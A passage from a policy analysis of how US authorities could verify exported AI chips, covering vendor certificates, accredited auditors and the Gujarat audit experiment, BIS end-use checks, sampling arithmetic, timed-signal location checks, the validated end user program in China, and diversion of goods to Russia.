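| Disposal | Which old machines it took back | What happened to the rest |

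A vendor knows most about the shipment and least about the people who later use the chips. But if a distributor arranged the delivery, the chip designer may know nothing about the seals or the carrier.

American guidance already encourages sellers to collect statements from their customers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS advised sellers in May 2025 to obtain a detailed certification from the end user, and a written attestation that the end user may operate at the data centre and that the data centre has the necessary infrastructure. A seller can check some of this itself, such as the power supply. A hundred H100 servers can draw about a megawatt, so a buyer whose building has an ordinary office supply will probably not run them there. Adequate power shows that the buyer could use the chips at that address but does not prove that it will.

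A careful vendor could still write a useful annual certificate. It could list the serial numbers delivered to each address and every chip returned for repair. It could also attach the operator's latest count, labeled as the operator's, and note any differences from its own records. In the invented example, the vendor would certify that it received 130 failed chips, not 176. Such a certificate would give BIS much more information than a signed assurance that "our customers maintain appropriate security", and the vendor would not have to vouch for guards it had never seen.

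The rescinded code could also help sellers of H200s write the description of physical security that they must give BIS. A seller could use the code to question the buyer about its patrols, response times, windows and disposal records. The buyer would find it harder to answer vaguely, and BIS would have specific claims to check.

To certify more than this, a vendor would need rights in its sales contract, such as permission to inspect the racks or compare serial numbers every six months. A chip designer with a long queue of customers could probably insist on such terms. A small distributor that did so might lose the order to a less demanding competitor, unless the law required every seller to include the terms.

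## How certificates are checked

Suppose the Texas server maker certifies to BIS that its Malaysian customer still has all its chips. BIS could compare the certificate with other documents, leave the server maker to audit its customer, require a visit from an outside assessor, or send an American official. A trusted server could also exchange timed signals with the chips to estimate where they are. These checks are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to fool, but the last can't replace the others because it shows where a chip is, not who is using it.

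| Check | Who does it | Who pays | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of papers | The vendor's staff, an auditor or BIS | Whoever employs the reviewer | Genuine documents |
| Vendor's own audit | The vendor's compliance staff | The vendor | The vendor's willingness to lose a customer |
| Outside assessment | An independent firm | Usually the company under audit | Who chooses the assessor |
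| Government end-use check | BIS officers and other American officials | American taxpayers | Access to the site, and enough officers |
| Timed signals | Servers that the chip designer would probably run | Mostly the chip designer | Secret keys inside the chips |

### Papers and the vendor's own audit

A document review works best when the documents come from people with different interests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests tracing each chip in a random sample through the licence, invoice, export filing, carrier's tracking data and warehouse log. If a Malaysian customer's invoice lists 800 chips and the warehouse received 720, the reviewer can ask about the other 80. The carrier's records are especially useful because the carrier normally gains nothing by lying about the number of crates.

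Document checks catch mistakes and careless smugglers, but they are much weaker against careful smugglers, who can forge the warehouse log or resell the chips after the last document in the file. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks low in effectiveness and doubt that a reviewer could follow chips far beyond the first foreign reseller without access to that company's books. BIS has the authority to do these reviews, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically BIS does them.

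Customers' own statements are the weakest evidence in the file. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) calls them "self-representations" and points out that people who plan to evade export controls will not admit it. A vendor can compare the statements with commercial databases of company filings, which might show, for instance, that a new Malaysian company shares a director with a firm in Shenzhen. But the databases can be incomplete or out of date.

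Officials decide nearly every licence application from documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, for goods of all kinds, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. In the fiscal year, officials completed only 54 checks on buyers before licensing, fewer than one for every 500 applications.

A vendor's own audit can go further than a check of the paperwork, because the vendor can refuse to ship more chips until it has visited the customer's data centre. But the vendor may lose that customer over the audit, and its compliance staff may work for the same executive as its sales staff. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to its chief executive,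 Jensen Huang, and to the board. This makes it harder for a sales manager to hide bad news, although the chief executive and the board also want to sell chips.

Internal audits also tend to check whether staff followed the procedure. An auditor may confirm that a salesman asked who owned the customer and filed the answer, without finding out whether the answer was true. BIS's annual report gives no count of vendors' audits, so an outsider can't tell from it how often, if ever, the typical vendor visits its customers.

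### Accredited outside assessors

An outside assessor does not have a seller's financial interest in chip sales. But the United States has no system for accrediting export auditors, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so there are currently no accredited audits of AI chip exports. The closest requirement in force is a laboratory test of H200 chips before they are shipped to China.

Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain exports to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, such as an accounting firm or a company that inspects industrial goods. BIS would approve the auditor's plan and could penalise the auditor for not carrying it out. The auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely, and they would have to report evidence of violations to BIS.

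Grunewald estimates that about 70 audit visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, assuming auditors visit sites with more chips more often. He puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for traveling to another country and counting servers. But even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be about 0.05 percent of the purchase price.

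The 95 percent figure would not apply equally to every site. If auditors chose the site for each visit at random, with probability proportional to the number of chips it holds, a data centre with 10,000 of the million chips would have a better than 98 percent chance of at least one visit during the 420 visits made over six months. For the Malaysian company with 800 chips, the chance would be only about 29 percent. Since smugglers often use small, new companies, auditors should probably visit these more often than their size would justify.

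Assessors could also look for problems that counting chips would miss. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud companies' billing records and allocation logs to find out how much computing each customer receives. They add that the companies would probably have to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. For the November 2026 rule on remote rental, an auditor would mainly need to know how many chips Chinese customers had at one time.

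The most doubtful part of Grunewald's proposal is that the importer would hire the auditor. An auditor who reports missing chips may lose the client, and other importers may avoid a firm known to be strict. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation would give auditors a reason to be strict, but the best experimental evidence suggests that this may not be enough.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the state certified the auditors, could remove them for false reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row.

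In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants over two years, randomly assigning about half to the new system and leaving the rest under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor from a common pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than the required measurements cost. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned a higher fee.

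The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to check how accurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

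Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new rules, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

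Some auditors still underreported pollution under the new system. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39 percent fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the common pool and the re-checks together. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

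Some of the evidence from Gujarat probably applies to chips. Auditors there already needed accreditation and could lose it, but they still misreported on a large scale. BIS could keep most of Grunewald's proposal but collect the fees from importers itself, assign the auditors at random, and send a second team to re-count a fifth of the sites. It should also be suspicious of cheap audits, because a firm that charges less than the air fare to inspect a data centre in Malaysia probably does not intend to visit it.

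Other features of the Gujarat experiment apply less well to chips. A textile plant can't move, and it can stay in business by polluting less. A front company that exists only to smuggle chips has no lawful business to protect, so it might respond to an honest audit by closing and reopening under another name. That would still make smuggling slower and more expensive. Bribery is a greater danger with chips, because a smuggler with $20 million worth can offer an auditor far more than the audit fee. Gujarat's regulator also had real power over the plants, and about a tenth of them had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. BIS can't cut off the electricity to a Malaysian data centre, though it can cut off its supply of American chips.

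### Government end-use checks

In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign company to see whether an exported item is where it should be and whether the company is using it as promised. Specialists at BIS choose the shipment and arrange the check. Afterward, the official recommends a rating of "favorable" if everything was in order, "unfavorable" if there were signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the official could not complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company.

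BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. The total covers all items BIS controls, and the annual report does not give a separate figure for AI chips. Grunewald thinks BIS does very few routine checks on AI chips.

Only 11 of these officers were abroad as of 2025, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. If they did 88 percent of the year's checks, they averaged about 147 each, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. Grunewald writes that one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, which includes every newly licensed country except Brazil. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026 but does not say how many went abroad.

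Other officials do the remaining checks. In a review of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS relied partly on International Trade Administration staff and had no guidance on their qualifications or impartiality. The International Trade Administration's main job is to promote American exports, so its staff may be reluctant to embarrass an American company's customer.

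An official on site can open a rack or ask a technician an unexpected question, which someone reviewing documents cannot do. But a visit shows only what was in the building that day, and BIS often notifies the foreign government or the company in advance, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. American prosecutors allege that one group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

Two recent audits found problems with how BIS manages the checks. The first, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), reviewed 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officials had rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so about one check in five failed to clear the buyer. BIS tries to choose risky shipments to check, so this share can't be used to estimate how many exports are diverted overall.

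BIS did not choose which checks to make consistently. One specialist searched shipments up to a year old and another went back five years, and most of those interviewed did not say whether they used BIS's targeting guidelines. The auditors also examined the records of 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting evidence in BIS's case system. Staff later found documents for many of these, but found none for seven, not even the official's report of the visit.

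The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), concerned China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 checks there over five years, while American companies made about 9.35 million exports, a ratio of one check for every 14,600 exports. Most exports to China are harmless and don't need inspection, so the lack of follow-up is more worrying than the ratio. BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open for months or years, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers did not know until the auditors told them. In 13 cases, staff had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to an internal watch list.

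BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. That is a fair point about enforcement in general, but it is less reassuring for certificates, because a visit is the main way BIS can find out whether a distant data centre matches its description.

More money may help. Congress roughly doubled BIS's funding between 2013 and 2024, and funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to the GAO. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources.

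### How many chips to inspect

An officer who visits a hall of 10,000 chips doesn't have time to examine them all, but a random sample can be surprisingly informative. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and the officer looks for *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 chips, or 5 percent, are missing. Each chip the officer looks for then has a 95 percent chance of being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample are there is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent, so the officer has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 chips are missing, that chance falls to 26 percent with the same sample size.

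| Chips missing from 10,000 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5 percent) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 (1 percent) | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 50 (0.5 percent) | 26% | 78% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip requires a sample of about 3 divided by the share of chips that are missing. The size of the data centre hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. If 5 percent of chips were missing, a sample of 60 would work almost as well in a data centre with 100,000 chips as in a smaller one.

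Small thefts are therefore hard to catch in one visit. If a thief took 50 H100s, worth about $1.25 million, a sample of 60 would have roughly a three in four chance of missing the theft. But if an auditor drew a new sample of 60 every month and the 50 chips stayed missing, the chance of discovering a missing chip within a year would be about 97 percent.

Reading more chips in the same servers would help much less. An officer who opened 60 eight-chip servers would see 480 chips, but thieves probably take whole servers, so this would be little better than checking 60 chips in 60 different places.

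These figures assume that the officer chooses the chips at random from a complete list, which should come from the seller or BIS. If the operator supplies the list, it can leave out the missing chips, and if the operator chooses which racks to inspect, the chance of finding a gap may be zero. The operator must also give the officer access to every room, and must not have enough notice to borrow chips from elsewhere. The officer must read the serial numbers electronically from working chips, because anyone can print a sticker with a serial number on it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip's identity with the secret key inside it, which a dummy would not have.

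Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper ways to check a sample of chips. In a video inspection, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them which racks to open. The auditor might also ask them to hold up a code, because AI can now generate convincing live video. In the second method, BIS would select serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to an American embassy or trade office, which would examine and return them.

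Return requests use the same arithmetic as visits, but nobody has to travel. They also shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, since engineers already replace chips that fail (about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips) and BIS could lend the owner a spare. But BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

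### Measuring where a chip is

The timing check that BIS once suggested to applicants for national approval relies on signals covering about 200 kilometres of fibre per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and the answer arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each message contains a new random number, and the chip signs the message with its secret key, so a smuggler can't replay an old answer or answer from another chip that lacks the key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this method as harder to fake than a device's own GPS report or a location inferred from an internet address.

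The method is better at proving that a chip is near a server than that it is far away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or in a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection. The designer would need servers close to the chips, and even then the method would be less reliable near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or China.

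A smuggler could easily slow the signal, but that would only make the result inconclusive. Speeding it up is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre lines could make a chip look closer than it is if the server's operator had assumed the delays of an ordinary network. A cautious operator would instead assume the speed of radio signals through air, nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, and accept a larger circle, with a radius of 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond answer. A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers, or extract a chip's key and put it in a device that stays in Malaysia. CNAS cautions that commercial chips generally lack protection against well-funded attackers with physical access to them.

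The simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. Burga replies that this is itself a warning, since a smuggled chip would stop sending proof that it was in the right place. That is convincing for a data centre whose chips normally respond every day, but it doesn't help with chips in crates or warehouses, which can't respond until someone installs them, or with secure sites that have no outside connection.

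CSIS estimates that new firmware would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. Feasibility is more disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

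Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. Engineers had already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia had developed software that customers could install to monitor their chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia planned to offer the software first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger features for proving their identity. The software was voluntary at first. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia now says it will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

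This improves on a signed statement, but the vendor is still checking its own customers. As reported, the requirement does not cover foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, or resellers that never switch them on. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed signals as highly effective, but they base their ratings on judgment, not tests. A useful test would be to pay engineers to try to make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

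### The dispute over security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, objects that location checks could make chips less secure. The same chips run in American government offices, hospitals and military systems. A hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where those chips were. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the hacker might shut them down.

The group's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while still giving the government access to them. The government repeatedly assured the public that the chip was secure. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the part that gave the government access, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

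CSIS also warns that foreign customers who come to believe American chips contain backdoors may buy from suppliers that no American law requires to track their products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation.

Supporters of location checks reply that the Clipper chip is a poor comparison because it gave officials access to private data, whereas a timed signal requires only that the chip prove its identity. Burga notes that the result reveals an area tens to hundreds of miles across and nothing about the work the chip is doing. CNAS points to the security module in Apple's phones, which blocks unauthorised software while protecting the owner's privacy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, software experts told Reuters that companies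 could verify location without weakening a chip's security.

The reply is persuasive for a bare signed answer, since recent AI chips can already prove their identity this way. It is less persuasive for the software and records that go with that answer. Nvidia's software also collects information about the health and inventory of a customer's chips, so the customer has to trust it with more than a location. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to spies, even if each signal were harmless on its own. Whoever keeps the record would have to protect it very well, and could reduce the danger by storing only the country and the date of the last answer.

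A remote off switch is much more dangerous than a location check, because a flaw in it could stop a hospital's chips working rather than just reveal where they are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's most serious examples depend on an off switch. Some researchers still want to go beyond reporting. *5G CATS* (2026) criticises existing location checks because they leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector, and proposes hardware that would act against a chip outside its authorised area.

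Without such hardware, a person has to follow up each alarm. If the Malaysian company's 800 chips stopped responding, Nvidia could call the company and BIS could ask the Malaysian authorities for help, but the American official responsible for checking in person might be in Australia.

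## Earlier export and security programmes built on self-certification

Governments relied on companies' own assurances long before they controlled AI chips. The United States has relied on them for chipmaking equipment sent to China, cargo entering American ports and military information on contractors' computers. European governments rely on them for some exports of sensitive technology. Since 2022, many exporters have also asked foreign customers to promise not to resell goods to Russia.

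A programme with no known diversion has not necessarily worked. It may have deterred diversion, but it is also possible that inspectors found nothing, which is weak evidence if they made few visits, or that nobody looked. Official accounts often leave it unclear which of these happened.

### Chipmaking equipment for approved factories in China

BIS's validated end user (VEU) programme, which approves buyers in advance, began in June 2007 for companies in China under the Federal Register rule *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments chose the companies. The committee needs a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one, according to the copy of its procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

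Each approved company had to certify that it would use the items only at approved sites and only for civilian purposes, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a review of the programme's first year. BIS's rule let the company use the items in its own factory, consume them in production, or pass them on with BIS's permission. Commerce could write to the company to add conditions, such as a limit on how advanced its chips could be. These letters were confidential, so outsiders could not compare a factory's output with the company's promises.

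An ordinary licence usually lasted two years, but VEU status lasted until the government revoked it, so nobody had to reconsider a company on a fixed date. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) describes an annual report covering the previous calendar year, so a shipment could go unreported for about a year.

Commerce planned to review each company every six months, using public information, the company's own reports and intelligence. Once a company began receiving goods under the programme, officials would also check American customs records and exporters' data. If the results worried them, the committee could order a visit to the factory.

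The desk reviews could have caught some problems. If customs data showed twenty machines going to a factory with room for ten, an official could ask why. But the data can't show whether a machine that reached the right factory later left it, or whether the factory was making chips for the Chinese military. Someone would have to visit the factory to check, and GAO found that Commerce was not ready to do so.

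### A promise of inspections without an agreement to inspect

The approved companies had agreed to let American officials visit, but the Chinese government had not. In October 2007, the month Commerce approved the first five companies, China's Ministry of Commerce barred organisations in China from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve more companies until the two governments agreed on terms for the visits.

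Commerce tried to use a 2004 agreement that covered visits for ordinary licences. Visits under that agreement required an End-User Statement, a document from the Chinese ministry about the buyer and the goods. The VEU rule did not require one, so Commerce had to ask the companies to obtain statements voluntarily. It requested one visit on this basis, which the two governments then agreed to postpone while they negotiated.

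Commerce also lacked instructions for its own staff. In April 2008, ten months after the programme began, it circulated draft procedures for choosing which factories to visit, and the departments had still not agreed on them that September. The American export control officer in Beijing, who would probably have made some of the visits, told GAO that she knew of no procedures for carrying them out.

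GAO found that Commerce might not be able to tell whether anyone had diverted equipment, though GAO did not report any cases. The absence of known diversion in the programme's first year therefore mostly reflects a lack of inspection.

There was also little equipment to divert. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the programme. About 6 percent of American exports of such equipment to China had gone through the programme, and the rest under licences. Some suppliers kept using licences to avoid the extra paperwork of the End-User Statements, which were meant to make inspections possible.

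The older system's record is also hard to judge. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them, or 62 percent, required Commerce to check the goods after delivery. GAO learned how many checks Commerce had made and the results, but Commerce barred it from publishing the figures, arguing that they would help smugglers see where it was looking. That concern is reasonable for individual countries and products, but withholding the figures also prevented the public from finding out whether Commerce had made the required checks.

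GAO recommended suspending the programme until the United States had an agreement with China and procedures for visits. Commerce denied that it lacked an adequate way to oversee the exports. It replied that the 2004 agreement covered all inspections, that general procedures existed, and that it had to tailor each visit to the company. According to Burns (2008), a lawyer who blogged about the dispute, BIS said publicly that it had been able to check sites in China and was only trying to formalise the arrangements, but conceded that it might suspend the programme if that failed.

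Commerce's reply had some merit, and GAO changed its report to acknowledge the 2004 agreement. The title of the draft that Commerce saw stated that Commerce "lacks the ability" to ensure proper use, while the final title refers to challenges that "may limit" it. But the agreement only allowed Commerce to ask for visits, which does not show that it had made any, and Commerce would not show GAO its draft procedures.

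Commerce also objected to the word "trusted" because it wanted to stress how rigorously it screened companies. GAO pointed out that Commerce officials had used the word themselves, including before Congress.

The two governments reached a new agreement in January 2009, and BIS announced the programme's "full implementation" (BIS, 2009). GAO then closed both recommendations as implemented, noting that Commerce officials said they had begun visiting the factories. The agreement is classified, and neither GAO's note nor BIS's announcement includes the number of visits or the officials' findings.

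### Who owned the trusted companies

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, thought Commerce had chosen the wrong companies. Its 2008 paper *In China We Trust?* argued that two of the first five chosen had close ties to China's arms industry.

One was Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, a chipmaker. Its majority owner, through a chain of companies, was China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that also made military electronics. In 2006 the State Department had punished another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The other was BHA Aerocomposite, which made aircraft parts. It was owned by Boeing, the American materials company Hexcel and AVIC I, which built China's fighters and bombers.

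The Wisconsin Project described a simple way to cheat. An approved company could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a sister company that supplied the army. If Commerce found out, the only penalty might be the loss of VEU status.

Commerce replied to GAO that none of the five was a "Chinese company". Two were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one was listed in New York and Hong Kong. This doesn't address the criticism, because a joint venture with a foreign partner can still be accountable to a Chinese state conglomerate.

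But the Wisconsin Project showed opportunity and a possible motive for diversion, not that diversion had occurred. One of its examples also counts against the older system, in which officials reviewed sales one by one. In the early 1990s, Commerce licensed chipmaking and microwave equipment, useful for producing radar, to a subsidiary of the same conglomerate, which later exported an air surveillance radar to Iran. The Wisconsin Project renewed its criticism after a later approval, in *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program*.

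Another of the first five was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. In December 2024, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) blacklisted a Shanghai research company that bears SMIC's name. BIS said the company had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components that might support advanced chipmaking at blacklisted factories. BIS did not say that SMIC had misused anything it received as a validated end user. Still, a company's position can change a lot in 17 years, which is a good reason not to grant trusted status indefinitely.

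### From trusted status to annual licences

The same December 2024 rule removed three companies from the VEU programme. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) explains that the companies had either asked to leave or could no longer meet the requirements. A company might fail a requirement by diverting equipment, starting to serve military customers or keeping poor records, so the explanation doesn't show whether the programme had caught anyone.

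The next removals mattered much more commercially. In 2023 the Biden administration widened the programme so that a few foreign chipmakers could bring most American equipment into their Chinese factories. BIS announced the end of this arrangement in August 2025 in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), removing Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's, and a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC said its Nanjing factory would lose its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

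BIS complained that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, which put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not accuse any of these factories of diverting equipment. Neither their approval nor their later removal is evidence of whether self-certification worked.

BIS expected the removals to add 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, not counting the time a factory might have to wait for a machine.

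On December 30, 2025, the day before the status was due to end, Business Recorder (2025) reported that the US government had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in equipment during 2026. Yearly approval is a much stronger control than yearly certification, because the company has to persuade officials again when its licence expires each December, rather than leaving them to find a reason to object.

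The change soon affected SK Hynix, which wanted to install more American machines in Dalian and use the revenue to help pay for a $45 billion investment in New York. Wang (2026) reported in November, in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, that Washington was holding back approval. Lee (2026) wrote in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Commerce feared the machines would expand the factory or upgrade its technology. BIS had said in 2025 that it would license the factories' existing operations but not expansion or upgrades.

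The licence requirement has therefore held up a real request, but a known company made that request openly, so the case provides little evidence about whether licences stop secret diversion. The requirement also obstructs a company whose investment the United States wants, and Lee argues that American policy may not have taken enough account of South Korean chipmakers' interests.

Even a complete VEU record would be only a rough guide to AI chips. A silicon-etching machine may fill a small room and usually depends on the manufacturer's engineers for maintenance and spare parts, while a server with eight H100s fits in the back of a van. If a large machine stayed in its factory, its size and need for servicing may have had more to do with that than the certificate did.

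### Newer promises with more ways to check them

BIS still relies on companies' statements for chipmaking equipment, but its newer rules require more from them. In December 2024, it created a licence exemption that lets certain Chinese factories on the Entity List receive older types of equipment if they aren't making the most advanced chips. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS must receive notice 45 days before shipment, a report within 30 days of installation, and an annual report confirming that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. If a company learns otherwise, it has one business day to tell BIS.

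This is close to the annual certificate that some people want for AI chips, but BIS also uses the notice and the installation report. Officials have time to object after they receive the notice, and they learn from the installation report where to look. BIS also applies the exemption to factories that it openly distrusts. It put one of them, Wuhan Xinxin, on the Entity List because it saw a significant risk that the company would become involved in making advanced chips.

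A second exemption covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. The company that packages the memory with the processor must confirm in writing that it did so and sent the result to the right chip designer. The exporter must report any unexplained difference of more than 1 percent between the quantities shipped and returned to BIS within 60 days.

This arrangement is useful because it compares the records of two companies, but its percentage margin is a weakness, as it is in a count of chips. Out of 10,000 stacks, 100 could disappear without a report, enough for 16 H200s.

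### Promises not to resell to Russia

The trade with Russia since 2022 is the best test of customers' promises, because investigators have actually measured some of the diversion.

An exporter of sensitive goods commonly asks its customer to sign an end-user statement, in which the customer states who will use the goods, where and for what, and promises not to resell them to a forbidden country. Usually only the exporter examines the statement before shipment. The Chinese government's End-User Statements helped American officials get into a factory, but a statement signed by a private distributor in Kazakhstan or Turkey gives officials no right to enter its warehouse.

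After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners banned many exports of electronics to Russia. That summer, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems for *Silicon Lifeline* (2022). It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in them, most from American companies.

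This proves that the components reached Russian weapons, which certificates could not have established. It doesn't show how many customers had lied, because Russia had bought some of the parts before the invasion, and many were ordinary chips that anyone could once buy without a licence or an end-user statement.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts, uses Russian customs data to estimate that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods" (items important to its weapons) in the first ten months of 2023. This was only about 10 percent less than before the full-scale invasion. Companies headquartered in countries that had imposed the controls produced many of the goods, which often reached Russia through China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

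The 10 percent figure does not measure how often end-user statements fail. Some of the goods were Chinese products that Western law did not cover, and the total also depends on prices. If Russian buyers paid twice as much for each chip, the same spending would buy half as many, so the controls could have reduced supply considerably even though the value of imports hardly fell.

Economists can partly separate diversion from ordinary trade by comparing products. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), a study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, examines Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia. Economic growth in these countries, or a switch away from Russian suppliers, should have raised their imports of all kinds. Exports of sanctioned goods rose more sharply than exports of other goods,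 which suggests that some were going on to Russia. But the extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct Western exports to Russia.

Substantial diversion occurred, but the bans probably also prevented some. That effect came from the bans as a whole, including customs checks, bank restrictions and companies' decisions to leave Russia. None of these studies isolates the effect of a signed promise.

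Since March 20, 2024, the European Union has required its exporters to put a "no re-export to Russia" clause into contracts for certain sensitive products, unless the customer is in a partner country such as Japan or the United States. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and an exporter that learns of one must tell its national authority. Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer also agrees to monitor later resellers.

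The clause gives an honest exporter a way to punish a dishonest customer, but the deterrent may be small. Suppose a contract sets a penalty of 30 percent of the price, and a reseller has a one in ten chance of being caught:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The expected penalty is 3 percent of the price. A reseller that can charge a Russian buyer 50 percent extra would gain far more than that, unless it also expected to lose its supplier or face sanctions. The exporter would also have to find and sue the reseller, which is difficult if the reseller is a shell company that has already closed.

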